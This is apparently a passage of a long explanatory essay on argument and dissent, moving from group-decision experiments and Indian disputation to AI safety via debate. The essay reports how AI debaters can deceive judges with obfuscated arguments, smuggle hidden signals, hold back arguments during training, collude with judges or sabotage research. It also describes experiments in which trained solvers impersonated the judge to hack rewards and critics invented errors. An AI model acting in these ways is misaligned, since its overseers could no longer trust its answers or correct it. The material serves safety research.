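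A devil's advocate can still be useful. Earlier research had found that people who heard one made better judgments than people who heard no opposition. A devil's advocate can also help when a group already has real disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey studied groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups were less inclined to keep investing when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

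In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues combined disagreement with a different rule, which made groups stop at each step and recapitulate their discussion. They tested twelve groups of four students in each of four conditions. Disagreement helped the groups distinguish more points of view, recapitulation helped them connect these, and the two together worked best. Nyāya disputation had a similar rule about restating the other side's words. Twelve groups per condition is a small number, though, and a group can have a subtle view of a question and still be wrong.

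Nemeth also recommends a procedure that might produce something like sincere dissent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes people spending several days writing out why their own decision is wrong and then answering questions about it. She thinks this is about as close to a real dissenter as a group can get without having one.

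### Debaters who come to believe their side

Sincere and assigned debaters are harder to separate than these experiments suggest, because people often start to believe what they are told to argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random and gave the debaters fifteen minutes to prepare. Before the debate began, debaters were more likely to accept factual statements that helped their side. They also thought their side had the stronger case, and expected it to win when other people argued it in other rooms. Each of these effects was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

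An hour of hearing the other side's arguments barely changed this, even though the debaters could list more of those arguments afterwards. At two of the competitions, some debaters could win €50 for accurate answers and others only €5, but the larger prize had no clear effect. More experienced debaters distorted the facts less, but were just as overconfident about their side.

Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also got higher scores. If believing a claim helps people argue for it, someone who wants to win has a reason to believe it. A test for sincerity would then let in some of the victory-seekers it was supposed to exclude, because they would believe what they argued. A lawyer, for example, may believe in her client partly because she took the case. But competitive debaters have no duty to look for the truth, so the study can't show whether people who were trying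 to find it would persuade themselves as easily.

### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

*The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity* (Fisher, Knobe and colleagues, 2017) varied people's goal in arguing. The researchers paired 130 people online with someone who disagreed with them about subjects such as abortion, and each pair had three four-minute arguments. Some pairs were told to outperform each other and others to learn as much as they could. After each argument, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one side must be wrong, given that people hold opposite views on the issue.

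People who argued to win gave an average of 4.24, and those who argued to learn gave 3.39. A separate group of 100 people who hadn't argued with anyone gave 4.44. So arguing to win made little difference, but arguing to learn made people less inclined to think that the question had a right answer. The effect was smaller when 213 other people only prepared for an exchange that never happened. Those people were equally confident of their own views whichever goal they had.

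This challenges the view that friendly partners are the best truth-seekers. Two people who come to feel that they may both be right have less reason to find out which of them is wrong. Fisher and colleagues also mention unpublished work in which people who wanted to win chose better-informed opponents and produced better arguments. But they didn't measure whether anyone's opinions became more accurate, and on some of these subjects the cooperative pairs may have been right to doubt that there was one answer. Following an instruction for a few minutes is also very different from having a lifelong love of learning.

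In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 Americans, most of whom argued about politics with a chatbot. When people defended their own views, a debate and a collaborative discussion both softened their feelings about the other side, and the researchers detected no difference between the two. When people had to argue against their own views, the collaborative discussion softened their feelings more. The experiment measured attitudes, not whether people reached correct conclusions.

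Research on lasting dispositions is only beginning. In *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026) used four studies with 1,481 people in total to develop a 26-item questionnaire that measures how inclined a person is to dissent. Researchers could use such a measure to check whether groups do better with a habitual dissenter, which would come closer to testing character.

### Opponents who agree on a test

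Scientists who disagree sometimes try adversarial collaboration. They design a study together, agree in advance on what each side predicts, and often ask a neutral colleague to arbitrate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who popularised the method, used it in 2001 with Ralph Hertwig, who thought a well-known error about probability mostly disappears when people think in frequencies. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, Kahneman and Hertwig ran the agreed experiments but still interpreted the results differently.

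Kahneman said in a 2022 lecture that people hardly ever change their minds in these collaborations, because whoever gets the unwelcome result soon thinks of a reason why it doesn't count. But a year later, one of his own collaborations ended in agreement. He had found that everyday happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. With Mellers arbitrating again, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and concluded that happiness levels off only for the unhappiest people. That let each of them keep part of his original claim, which probably made agreement easier.

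These are a few participants' own reports, and scientists who volunteer for such a project may be unusually open-minded. Still, the method can be useful even if nobody changes their mind, because other people can see what each side predicted and what happened. This is close to what Dharmakīrti wanted for the people listening to a stubborn opponent. *Analysis Blinding*, a comment by a team that repeats other researchers' experiments, recommends that, in dealings with the original authors, the analysts also work without knowing which results favour whom, so they can't choose a method because it helps their side.

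### Questions without an answer key

Wason's puzzle is unusually well suited to debate. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) points out that its answer is fairly easy to explain once someone has understood it. A student who sees why the 7 matters can ask the others to imagine a vowel on the back, and they can check his reasoning for themselves. The explanation makes them competent to judge the answer, so they don't have to trust him, like him or rely on a wiser judge.

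Nyāya and Buddhist philosophers explained their arguments about whether a lasting self exists to each other for centuries, and many of them understood the other side very well without being convinced. If either side was right, explaining its answer didn't persuade opponents the way explaining the 7 does. We therefore can't infer from groups' high success rates on the puzzle how often philosophers who argue in the same way would reach the truth.

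Experimenters have the same difficulty. *Arguing about thought experiments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2023) investigates whether arguments affect people's judgments about the imaginary cases philosophers use. An experiment like this can show that people changed their minds, but not that they were right to. Counting how many people end up agreeing wouldn't show it either, because the card groups agreed on the wrong answer at least as often as on the right one, and researchers knew this only because they had an answer key.

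Some questions are in between, because the answer arrives later. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people estimated whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. They then saw feedback, discussed their reasons and estimated again. Eighty percent moved toward the correct answer, although the average move in the right direction was only about two percentage points larger than the average move in the wrong one. People had both feedback and discussion before the second estimate, so the result doesn't show how much the arguing contributed.

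Parts of a philosophical argument do resemble the puzzle. One person can often show another whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and a critic who wants to win may be good at finding a step that doesn't follow. Vātsyāyana's argument that the self had no beginning might easily pass that test. But a Buddhist and a Nyāya philosopher could agree that it was valid and still disagree about whether there is a self.

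## AI debate: rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy

Some AI researchers want a critic trained to win arguments to help people check answers that no person could check alone. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for answers that people prefer. When an answer is too hard for people to judge, this method rewards whatever looks right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system attack the answer. In AI debate, two systems argue before a weaker judge, often a person, whose verdict rewards one and penalises the other.

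AI debate is probably the strongest modern case for relying on rules, because the designers choose what the debaters gain by winning. They don't have to find honest debaters if they can make honesty the best way to win.

### A game with one winner

Both systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave more true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The debaters can be two copies of one system, which is trained over many debates to do whatever wins. After training, users can take the system's answer without running a debate.

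Debate uses a zero-sum rule so that each debater gains by exposing the other's lies. If the designers instead rewarded both debaters for a good, honest discussion, somebody would have to recognise honesty, which is the problem debate is meant to solve. Two debaters who could both win might also settle on the same convincing lie.

The argument for honesty depends on the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither debater could do better by changing only its own. Suppose a truthful debater beats a liar in 80% of debates, and two debaters with the same strategy each win half. One debater's chances of winning are then:

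| | Opponent tells the truth | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 50% | 80% |
| Lies | 20% | 50% |

If both debaters tell the truth, one that starts lying cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 20%. If both lie, one that starts telling the truth raises its chance from 50% to 80%. Mutual honesty is therefore the only equilibrium, and the designer has assumed nothing about the debaters except that they want to win.

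But the 80% depends on the judge. If a judge fell for lies 80% of the time, both debaters would lie, by the same reasoning. Irving and colleagues' proposal therefore rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they accept that only evidence can show whether this is true in a given setting. Dharmakīrti's similar rules needed a judge who could recognise a sound proof, but Irving and colleagues hope their rules will work with a judge who can recognise much less.

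Letting debaters choose their own answers also helps with a problem that no rule so far has solved. Suppose the town council asks two AI systems what made people ill, and both know what Ada and Ben knew. If one blames the well, the other can win by blaming the supper at the inn and pointing out that all twelve victims ate it. Neither system owns an inn or sells water, so neither loses anything by mentioning the supper. This works only if the debaters want nothing except to win.

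### Splitting a claim until the judge can check it

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes in a huge range to explain how a weak judge could settle a hard question. In a small version, one system, the proposer, says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually six. The other system, the challenger, makes the proposer split the range in half and say how many primes are in each half. The proposer says four in the lower half, which is true, and three in the upper half, which is false. The challenger picks the upper half, and they repeat the process.

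| Range the challenger picks | Primes claimed | Primes it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The counts for the two halves must add up to the number already claimed, so the proposer has to give a false count for at least one of them. After four splits, it is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check some additions and notice that 15 is 3 times 5. If the proposer had said six and split it truthfully, the challenger would have had no false count to pick.

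Doubling the range adds only one split, so about twenty splits are enough for numbers up to a million. More generally, Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. A judge who hears from a single system can settle only problems whose answers come with a proof the judge can check quickly.

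"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, in which a program acting as judge saw only a few pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one for the true digit and one for a false one, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. Requiring the liar to name its false digit in advance raised that to 88.9%. However, the liar could choose which pixels to show but couldn't misreport them.

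*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little a judge needs to read. In its method, one debater writes down every step of a calculation and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, its claimed result, and the two values used to calculate it. Identifying one step among a million takes about 20 bits (yes-or-no digits), so the judge reads about 23 bits in all. The paper proves that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If the answer depends on every part of the input, the judge can't read much less than this.

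This saves the judge's time, but one debater still has to write out a million steps. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger can always find the wrong step.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports on experiments around 2020 in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters avoided questions, or used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Nyāya authors would have recognised many of the debaters' tricks. The researchers added a rule for each trick. Their rule against ambiguity makes use of AI debaters being software. When a debater makes a statement, a copy of the debater is saved, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its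 answer to fit.

The researchers found no rule that would stop obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly locate. Their simplest example uses the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that this number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. A dishonest proposer says that the number is prime, then splits this into two claims, that it has no factors below a certain point and none above it. The challenger knows that at least one claim is false, but it would have to find a factor to know which, so it can only guess, and guess again at the next split. If reaching the one false claim takes twenty correct guesses, the challenger succeeds in about one in a million debates. In nearly all the others, the judge checks a true claim and sides with the dishonest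 proposer.

The judge can't rule against a long argument just because the challenger says it must contain a mistake, since a dishonest challenger can say the same about a sound argument. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, almost every step that anyone checks turns out to be correct. An honest challenger is therefore in much the same position as Vācaspati's Brahmin at court.

The factoring example is artificial, and Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust that particular argument. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about a ball on a string. To build one, the proposer chooses a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim supports its answer, then repeats the process for the new claim. After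 enough repetitions, it either is defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything. Here too, the proposer doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge in debates like these should trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win even against a liar with far more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the whole argument may be much too long to write out, even when the system's own route to the answer is short.

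### Estimating how likely each claim is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the splitting without making the challenger find the flaw. They first published the method in 2025, and in July 2026 corrected an error in its main theorem. The prover makes and defends a claim, while the estimator only says how likely things are to be true. They proceed as follows:

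1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator says how likely "yes" is. The prover's starting reward is larger, on average, the more this estimate favours its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims. If these imply a different probability for the question than its earlier estimate, the prover gains by predicting the direction of the difference and loses by getting it wrong.
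4. The prover picks a sub-claim, and they repeat the process with it. Later rounds count for more.
5. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimate was from the person's answer.

Suppose a lying prover splits its claim into ten sub-claims that must all be true for the main claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator says that the main claim is false, that one of the ten is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them. If it picks a true sub-claim, the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If it hides the flaw among ten more, the next estimate is off by about one point. The prover therefore gets very little reward, even though nobody has found the flaw.

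Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover strategy, some estimator with not too much more computing power can stop the prover from earning much more, on average, than its correct answers deserve. They also prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument earns the full reward however the estimator behaves. Together, these results imply that a prover does best by answering nearly every question correctly, provided the estimator responds well to the prover's strategy. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

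For an argument to be suitable, the prover must be able to answer all of its own sub-claims, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* (rho) must be fairly small.

For example, suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is whatever most of them find. At least 17 of the 66, or about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn it, so *ρ* is about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, one mistake could overturn the conclusion, and *ρ* is 50. A proof with a hundred necessary steps has a *ρ* of 100.

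The protocol may therefore reject a correct but delicate argument, because it can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated false one. Erring this way seems right if accepting a false answer is dangerous, but it excludes much of mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The guarantee against lying applies only on average over many questions, so the prover could still get away with a wrong answer to a particular one. Their proof also allows the estimator computing power that grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each split, so the prover has to keep that number small.

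### Checking a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a simpler protocol that handles equally stable arguments and gives a guarantee for each question. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as majority vote. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. If its answers don't yield the original claim under that rule, the proposer loses at once.

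The challenger then calculates how sensitive the argument is to mistakes, using the same quantity *ρ*. If *ρ* is over an agreed limit, the proposer loses. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the result, and the debate continues with that one. At the end a person judges a single claim.

In the drug example, a proposer that says 66 studies are favourable when most are not must be lying about at least 17 of them, so picking one of the 66 at random catches a lie about a quarter of the time. If the proposer claims only 50 favourable studies, it may have told just one lie, which a random pick would probably miss. The sensitivity limit stops the proposer from using an argument like that.

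Suppose an argument has three levels of splits, each into 99 sub-claims, and *ρ* is 4 at each level. One run of the protocol then catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64 (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4), and about 190 runs catch it 95% of the time. Each run needs one human judgement, so this takes about 190 judgements, compared with nearly a million to check everything.

Honest and correct play is a dominant strategy here, meaning it is best whatever the other debater does. This guarantee is better than the prover-estimator one, where a good estimator's strategy may depend on the prover's in a complicated way. The new challenger doesn't need to predict the proposer or know which sub-claims are false. The honest proposer still needs a correct argument that is stable enough, and must be able to answer its own sub-claims.

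Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can question but not look inside. When every way of splitting the claim has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* at each of *d* levels, the challenger and judge together need on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> human judgements to find a flaw reliably. In the three-level example, being right 95% of the time would take at least 58 judgements. This is consistent with the result that a judge may need to read only 23 bits, because the challenger in that result had unlimited computing power and already knew where the mistake was.

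The challenger now acts more like an auditor than a debater, measuring how fragile the argument is and drawing a sub-claim at random. In simple cases, an ordinary program could do both. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with one system that proves its answers to the judge. Like Li and colleagues' protocol, some of its methods need a calculation that stays correct despite a few wrong judgements. Arguments this robust may not need an opponent that tries to win.

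### Winning honestly for another purpose

A debater can argue for the right verdict without lying and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) imagines a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and a debater proves it with evidence selected to suggest that someone neglected the bridge's maintenance. The judge never asked about maintenance and nobody debated it, so the judge may leave with an opinion about it that only one side shaped.

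They study this problem in the 2023 protocol, where the proposer repeatedly reports probabilities and the challenger can object to a wrong one. Both debaters estimate the probabilities from samples, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. This lets the proposer shift every report slightly up or down to signal the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. Small enough shifts hardly affect its chance of winning, but the information they carry adds up at least in proportion to the number of rounds, until the transcript reveals much of the answer.

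Holland and colleagues measure what someone could learn from the transcript. They don't show that a judge would notice or believe the signal. Learning about bad maintenance might be useful, but the danger is that the debater decides what else the judge learns, much as Ben did when he left out the supper.

Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting the challenger object to a pattern. The proposer loses if its reports over recent rounds lean too far in one direction on average, even if each report is acceptable by itself. Under this rule, an honest proposer making a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose reports all lean by more than a certain amount wins less than 1%. Checking more rounds catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more work. A proposer could presumably avoid the check by alternating its shifts so that they cancel out, and Holland and colleagues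 don't claim to have stopped every way of sending hidden information.

### Best play and trained systems

A theorem about best play doesn't show what a trained system will do. In an equilibrium, neither debater gains by changing strategy alone, but training may never reach one. Irving and colleagues say that no practical system can play perfectly. They hope debaters that play nearly perfectly will also try to be honest, but admit this is "far from a solid argument". They also describe how training could cycle. Once both debaters learn to be honest, they get no practice at exposing lies and lose the ability to do it. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

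The prover-estimator theorem has a similar gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing how to construct it, but nobody can carry out the construction because each step requires the true answers. Developers would have to train an estimator and hope it came close. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the estimator for several rounds for every round of prover training, so that the prover always faces a well-prepared opponent. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy. This is plausible because a dominant strategy remains the best one as the opponent changes, but they haven't tested it.

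Researchers have begun to train AI systems by debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge decides whether one debater's answer to a mathematical question is correct, and the other debater wins if the judge decides it isn't. The judge is instructed to ignore persuasive language, though it can try to do so and fail. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the study as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a system earns rewards without doing the task properly. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. One would expect this if training rewards whatever wins and the judge is only fairly good.

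### What the judge has to be able to do

The theorems about prover-estimator debate and random checking define the judge's answers to the simplest questions as correct. If a real judge always makes the same mistake, an honest debater who contradicts it loses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Voudouris and colleagues that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might reduce the risk.

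Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on obscure technical subjects. About half the judges began with a false belief. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single system that argued for one answer didn't help. But the judges chose between two statements, so even after a debate they did only a little better than guessing. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that fall may have been due to chance.

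Caraka's advice about long-winded sentences still seems to work. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies, or a framing that exploits first impressions. These tactics moved judgements 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates whose tactics swayed at least one AI judge, so the tactics may have less effect in typical debates. They also couldn't establish an effect for any single tactic. Still, if developers trained a system on verdicts like these, it could learn to use such tactics.

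Philosophical questions fail to meet many of the theorems' conditions. Li and colleagues' protocol requires an agreed way of combining sub-claims, but Nyāya and Buddhist philosophers disagreed even about what a proof should contain. The protocol must also end in questions the judge can answer reliably. If debaters split up Vātsyāyana's argument that the self had no beginning, they would soon reach the question of whether people have lived before, and the judge would probably answer according to his religion. Many philosophical arguments also depend on every premise, so a strict limit on sensitivity would reject even sound ones. A philosopher could instead offer many independent considerations, but people would then disagree about how to weigh them.

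Irving and colleagues thought someone could reasonably believe that debate works for telling a cat from a dog but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because judges may not let go of mistaken moral feelings.

They also suggest that the judge should reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it can show that its ignorance is justified. In a debate about the self, a debater might then win by showing that the answer depends on a premise the judge can't check. That would be more honest than a confident verdict, and it would tell people where the disagreement lies. But the judge would have to distinguish unanswerable questions from those that only seem so. Irving and colleagues warn that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain.

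## AI debaters' motives: what the rules still assume

The theorems about AI debate assume that debaters want to win and want nothing else. This asks much less of them than Jayanta asked of partners in discussion, but it is still an assumption about motives, and designers can't make it true just by offering a reward. A system may come out of its earlier training with other aims. (In this section, an AI system "wants" or "values" something if it would give up some of the reward for winning to get it.)

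### How much a lie would have to be worth

Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and a debater wins 90% of the time when it tells the truth and 20% when it lies. Its average score per debate is then 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) if it tells the truth and −0.6 (0.2 − 0.8) if it lies. Lying lowers its average score by 1.4, so a debater that cares only about its score will tell the truth.

Now suppose the debater also wants the judge to believe the lie, perhaps because the judge would then approve a program with a hidden flaw. It succeeds only when it wins the debate, which happens a fifth of the time. It will therefore lie if a fifth of the value it places on deceiving the judge is more than 1.4, that is, if it values the deception at more than 7.

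That may sound safe, since a win is worth only 1. But the figure falls quickly as the judge gets worse:

| How often a lie wins | What lying costs on average | Value above which deception pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 34 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 7 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 1 |

The designers could raise the stakes. If a win scored +10 and a loss scored -10, a lie that wins 20% of the time would be worth telling only for a debater that valued the deception at more than 70. But nobody knows how much an AI system values its hidden aims, if it has any, so nobody knows whether a threshold of 70 is high enough to deter it.

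Training has an advantage over prize money. Developers use the reward to adjust the system, making behavior that won more likely and behavior that lost less likely, rather than leaving the system to decide whether lying is worth losing the reward. A system that kept lying and losing would come to lie less, however much it had valued lying. But training acts only on behavior during training, and a system might behave well then and differently later.

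The debater may also have a hidden aim that it can pursue without lying about the answer. Holland and colleagues, who gave the example of the unsafe bridge, describe such a debater's overall goal as its success at the task plus some multiple of its success at the hidden aim. Suppose that slanting the evidence about the bridge lowers the debater's chance of winning from 90% to 89%. Its average reward falls by only 0.02, so even a slight interest in what the judge believes about the bridge's maintenance would be enough to make slanting worthwhile. The reward therefore discourages false answers much more than it discourages slanted evidence for true ones.

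### What a developer would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example system does AI research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking data. One copy answers the developers' questions and can't run code. Another works for about twelve hours in an isolated datacentre and sends out a paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre.

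The argument has four main claims, and each depends on assumptions about the debaters, the judge or the setting:

| The developer must show that | This assumes that |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | The debaters don't hold back arguments that would win |
| A system that plays this well gives correct answers in most cases | Obfuscated arguments don't win, small doubts don't overturn conclusions, and the human judgements have little systematic error |
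| The system stays about as accurate in use | The developers keep putting its work to debate and retraining it |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs can't coordinate |

The assumption that debaters don't hold back depends most directly on motive. A debater might know a good objection but never use it, because it doesn't want people to learn about that kind of objection. Training would then never reward the objection, and the debater would appear to have learned all it could. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. But its reward would also stay up if the opponent was holding back, and the opponent may be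 a copy of the same system.

Their approach does make the question of motive more manageable. A developer would only need to show that the system isn't passing up much reward, not define or detect scheming. Researchers have a better chance of showing this because it concerns the system's behaviour.

A system might also argue honestly during training and stop once people rely on it. Buhl and colleagues therefore have developers put every answer and action to debate during deployment too, and retrain the system at regular intervals. They also assume that each remaining error does as much damage as possible, as if the system were a skilled enemy. Suppose the system takes 2,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad. If sabotage needs 100 bad actions, the expected 20 are far too few. But if each run could build on the last, five runs might be enough, so the developers reset the datacentre between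 runs.

The judge's motives matter as well. People can't judge every debate, so the sketch uses an AI system that imitates human judges. That system might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Medieval Indian authors demanded good character of judges when they stopped demanding it of debaters, and Buhl and colleagues have to demand something similar of their AI judge. They suggest testing whether the judge could deceive people this way, but doubt that the test would work on a very capable judge. Systems that should be checking each other may cooperate instead, as METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 when it investigated supposedly isolated OpenAI agents.

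Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a finished system, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues' sketch than to most safety cases, because much of the sketch is about how to train the system and keep checking it.

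### Training away a bad instruction

The August 2026 experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested whether rewarding a model for winning could overcome a bad motive, or at least an instruction to act as if it had one. One Gemini model played both the solver of competition-style mathematics problems and the critic of its answers, and a weaker Gemini model judged each debate eight times. The solver's reward was the share of these verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

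With ordinary prompts, the accuracy of the solver trained with a critic peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a solver trained without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed a bit less than half the gap. The critic made a larger difference later in training. Without it, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and was doing so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. Its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The solver trained with a critic stayed near its peak accuracy.

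The researchers then told the solver to give wrong final answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Its accuracy started much lower than usual, but with training it peaked at about the same level as that of a solver with ordinary prompts, and by then its behaviour looked the same too. This also happened without a critic, so the reward was enough to override the instruction. The critic kept the judge reliable afterwards.

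The researchers call this a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehaviour for future work. The caveat is important because a prompt tells a system what to do in one debate, and ignoring it was probably the easiest way to win. A system that had learned to prefer wrong answers might value them at more than 7, or might answer correctly until training ended.

In another version, the researchers weakened the judge and told both debaters to mislead it. The solver again learned to answer correctly, because its dishonest answers lost debates. But training didn't stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors, because the judge often believed them and the critic won.

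Training also overrode good instructions. The usual prompt included instructions for the critic to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, and it quibbled about the wording of problems as much as a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the solver. If a developer gave a debater a good character and then rewarded it for winning, training might override the character too.

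A simple procedural rule, a word limit, did more good. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes, much as a strict timekeeper would have cut off the explanation Polus needed.

The experiments also count against Aristotle's view that the truth is easier to prove. A critic rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so fairly well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too erratic or too hard to persuade.

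### Competitive and collaborative debaters

If competition can erode an instruction to be honest, debaters who don't compete might be preferable. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared debaters who compete with debaters who don't. Pairs of AI models had to decide whether another model's response contained a mistake, for example whether a mathematics problem it had written met all the requirements. Because different models miss different mistakes, pairs that always settled on the right verdict when either model had it would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone.

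Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of debate between pairs of AI models. Competitive debaters argued for opposite verdicts before a judge, consensus-seeking debaters tried to agree, and collaborative debaters were told to supply missing evidence and accept each other's correct points. The score penalised missed mistakes more than false alarms. In four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone. Consensus-seeking debate also did worse than the better model on average, and only collaborative debate did better.

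The competitive debaters misread the task's requirements and overstated their case, faults that also appear in the Nyāya lists and Caraka's advice. The consensus-seekers repeated each other, and the stronger model sometimes gave up a correct verdict to agree with the weaker model. Ben, who was sincere, made the same mistake when he gave in to Ada.

Some of the collaborative debaters' improvement may have come from extra rules rather than character. They had to look for weaknesses in their own arguments, say how confident they were, and support claims with quotations, which the system checked word for word against the source. The models were also only following instructions, since nobody had trained them on the results of their debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that the main benefit of competition appeared during training, so Chen and colleagues may have tested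 competitive debate under conditions that don't suit it.

Chen and colleagues also prove that collaborative debate is at least as good as competitive debate, but their proof assumes much of what is in dispute. They define collaborative debaters as ones who want to tell the judge something informative about the truth. They then compare the collaborators' best equilibrium with the competitors' worst, in which messages have nothing to do with the truth and a sensible judge ignores them. Chen and colleagues accept that competitive debaters can reach a more informative equilibrium. Their proof shows how useful good motives would be, but not how to get debaters who have them.

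### Trying to train good character

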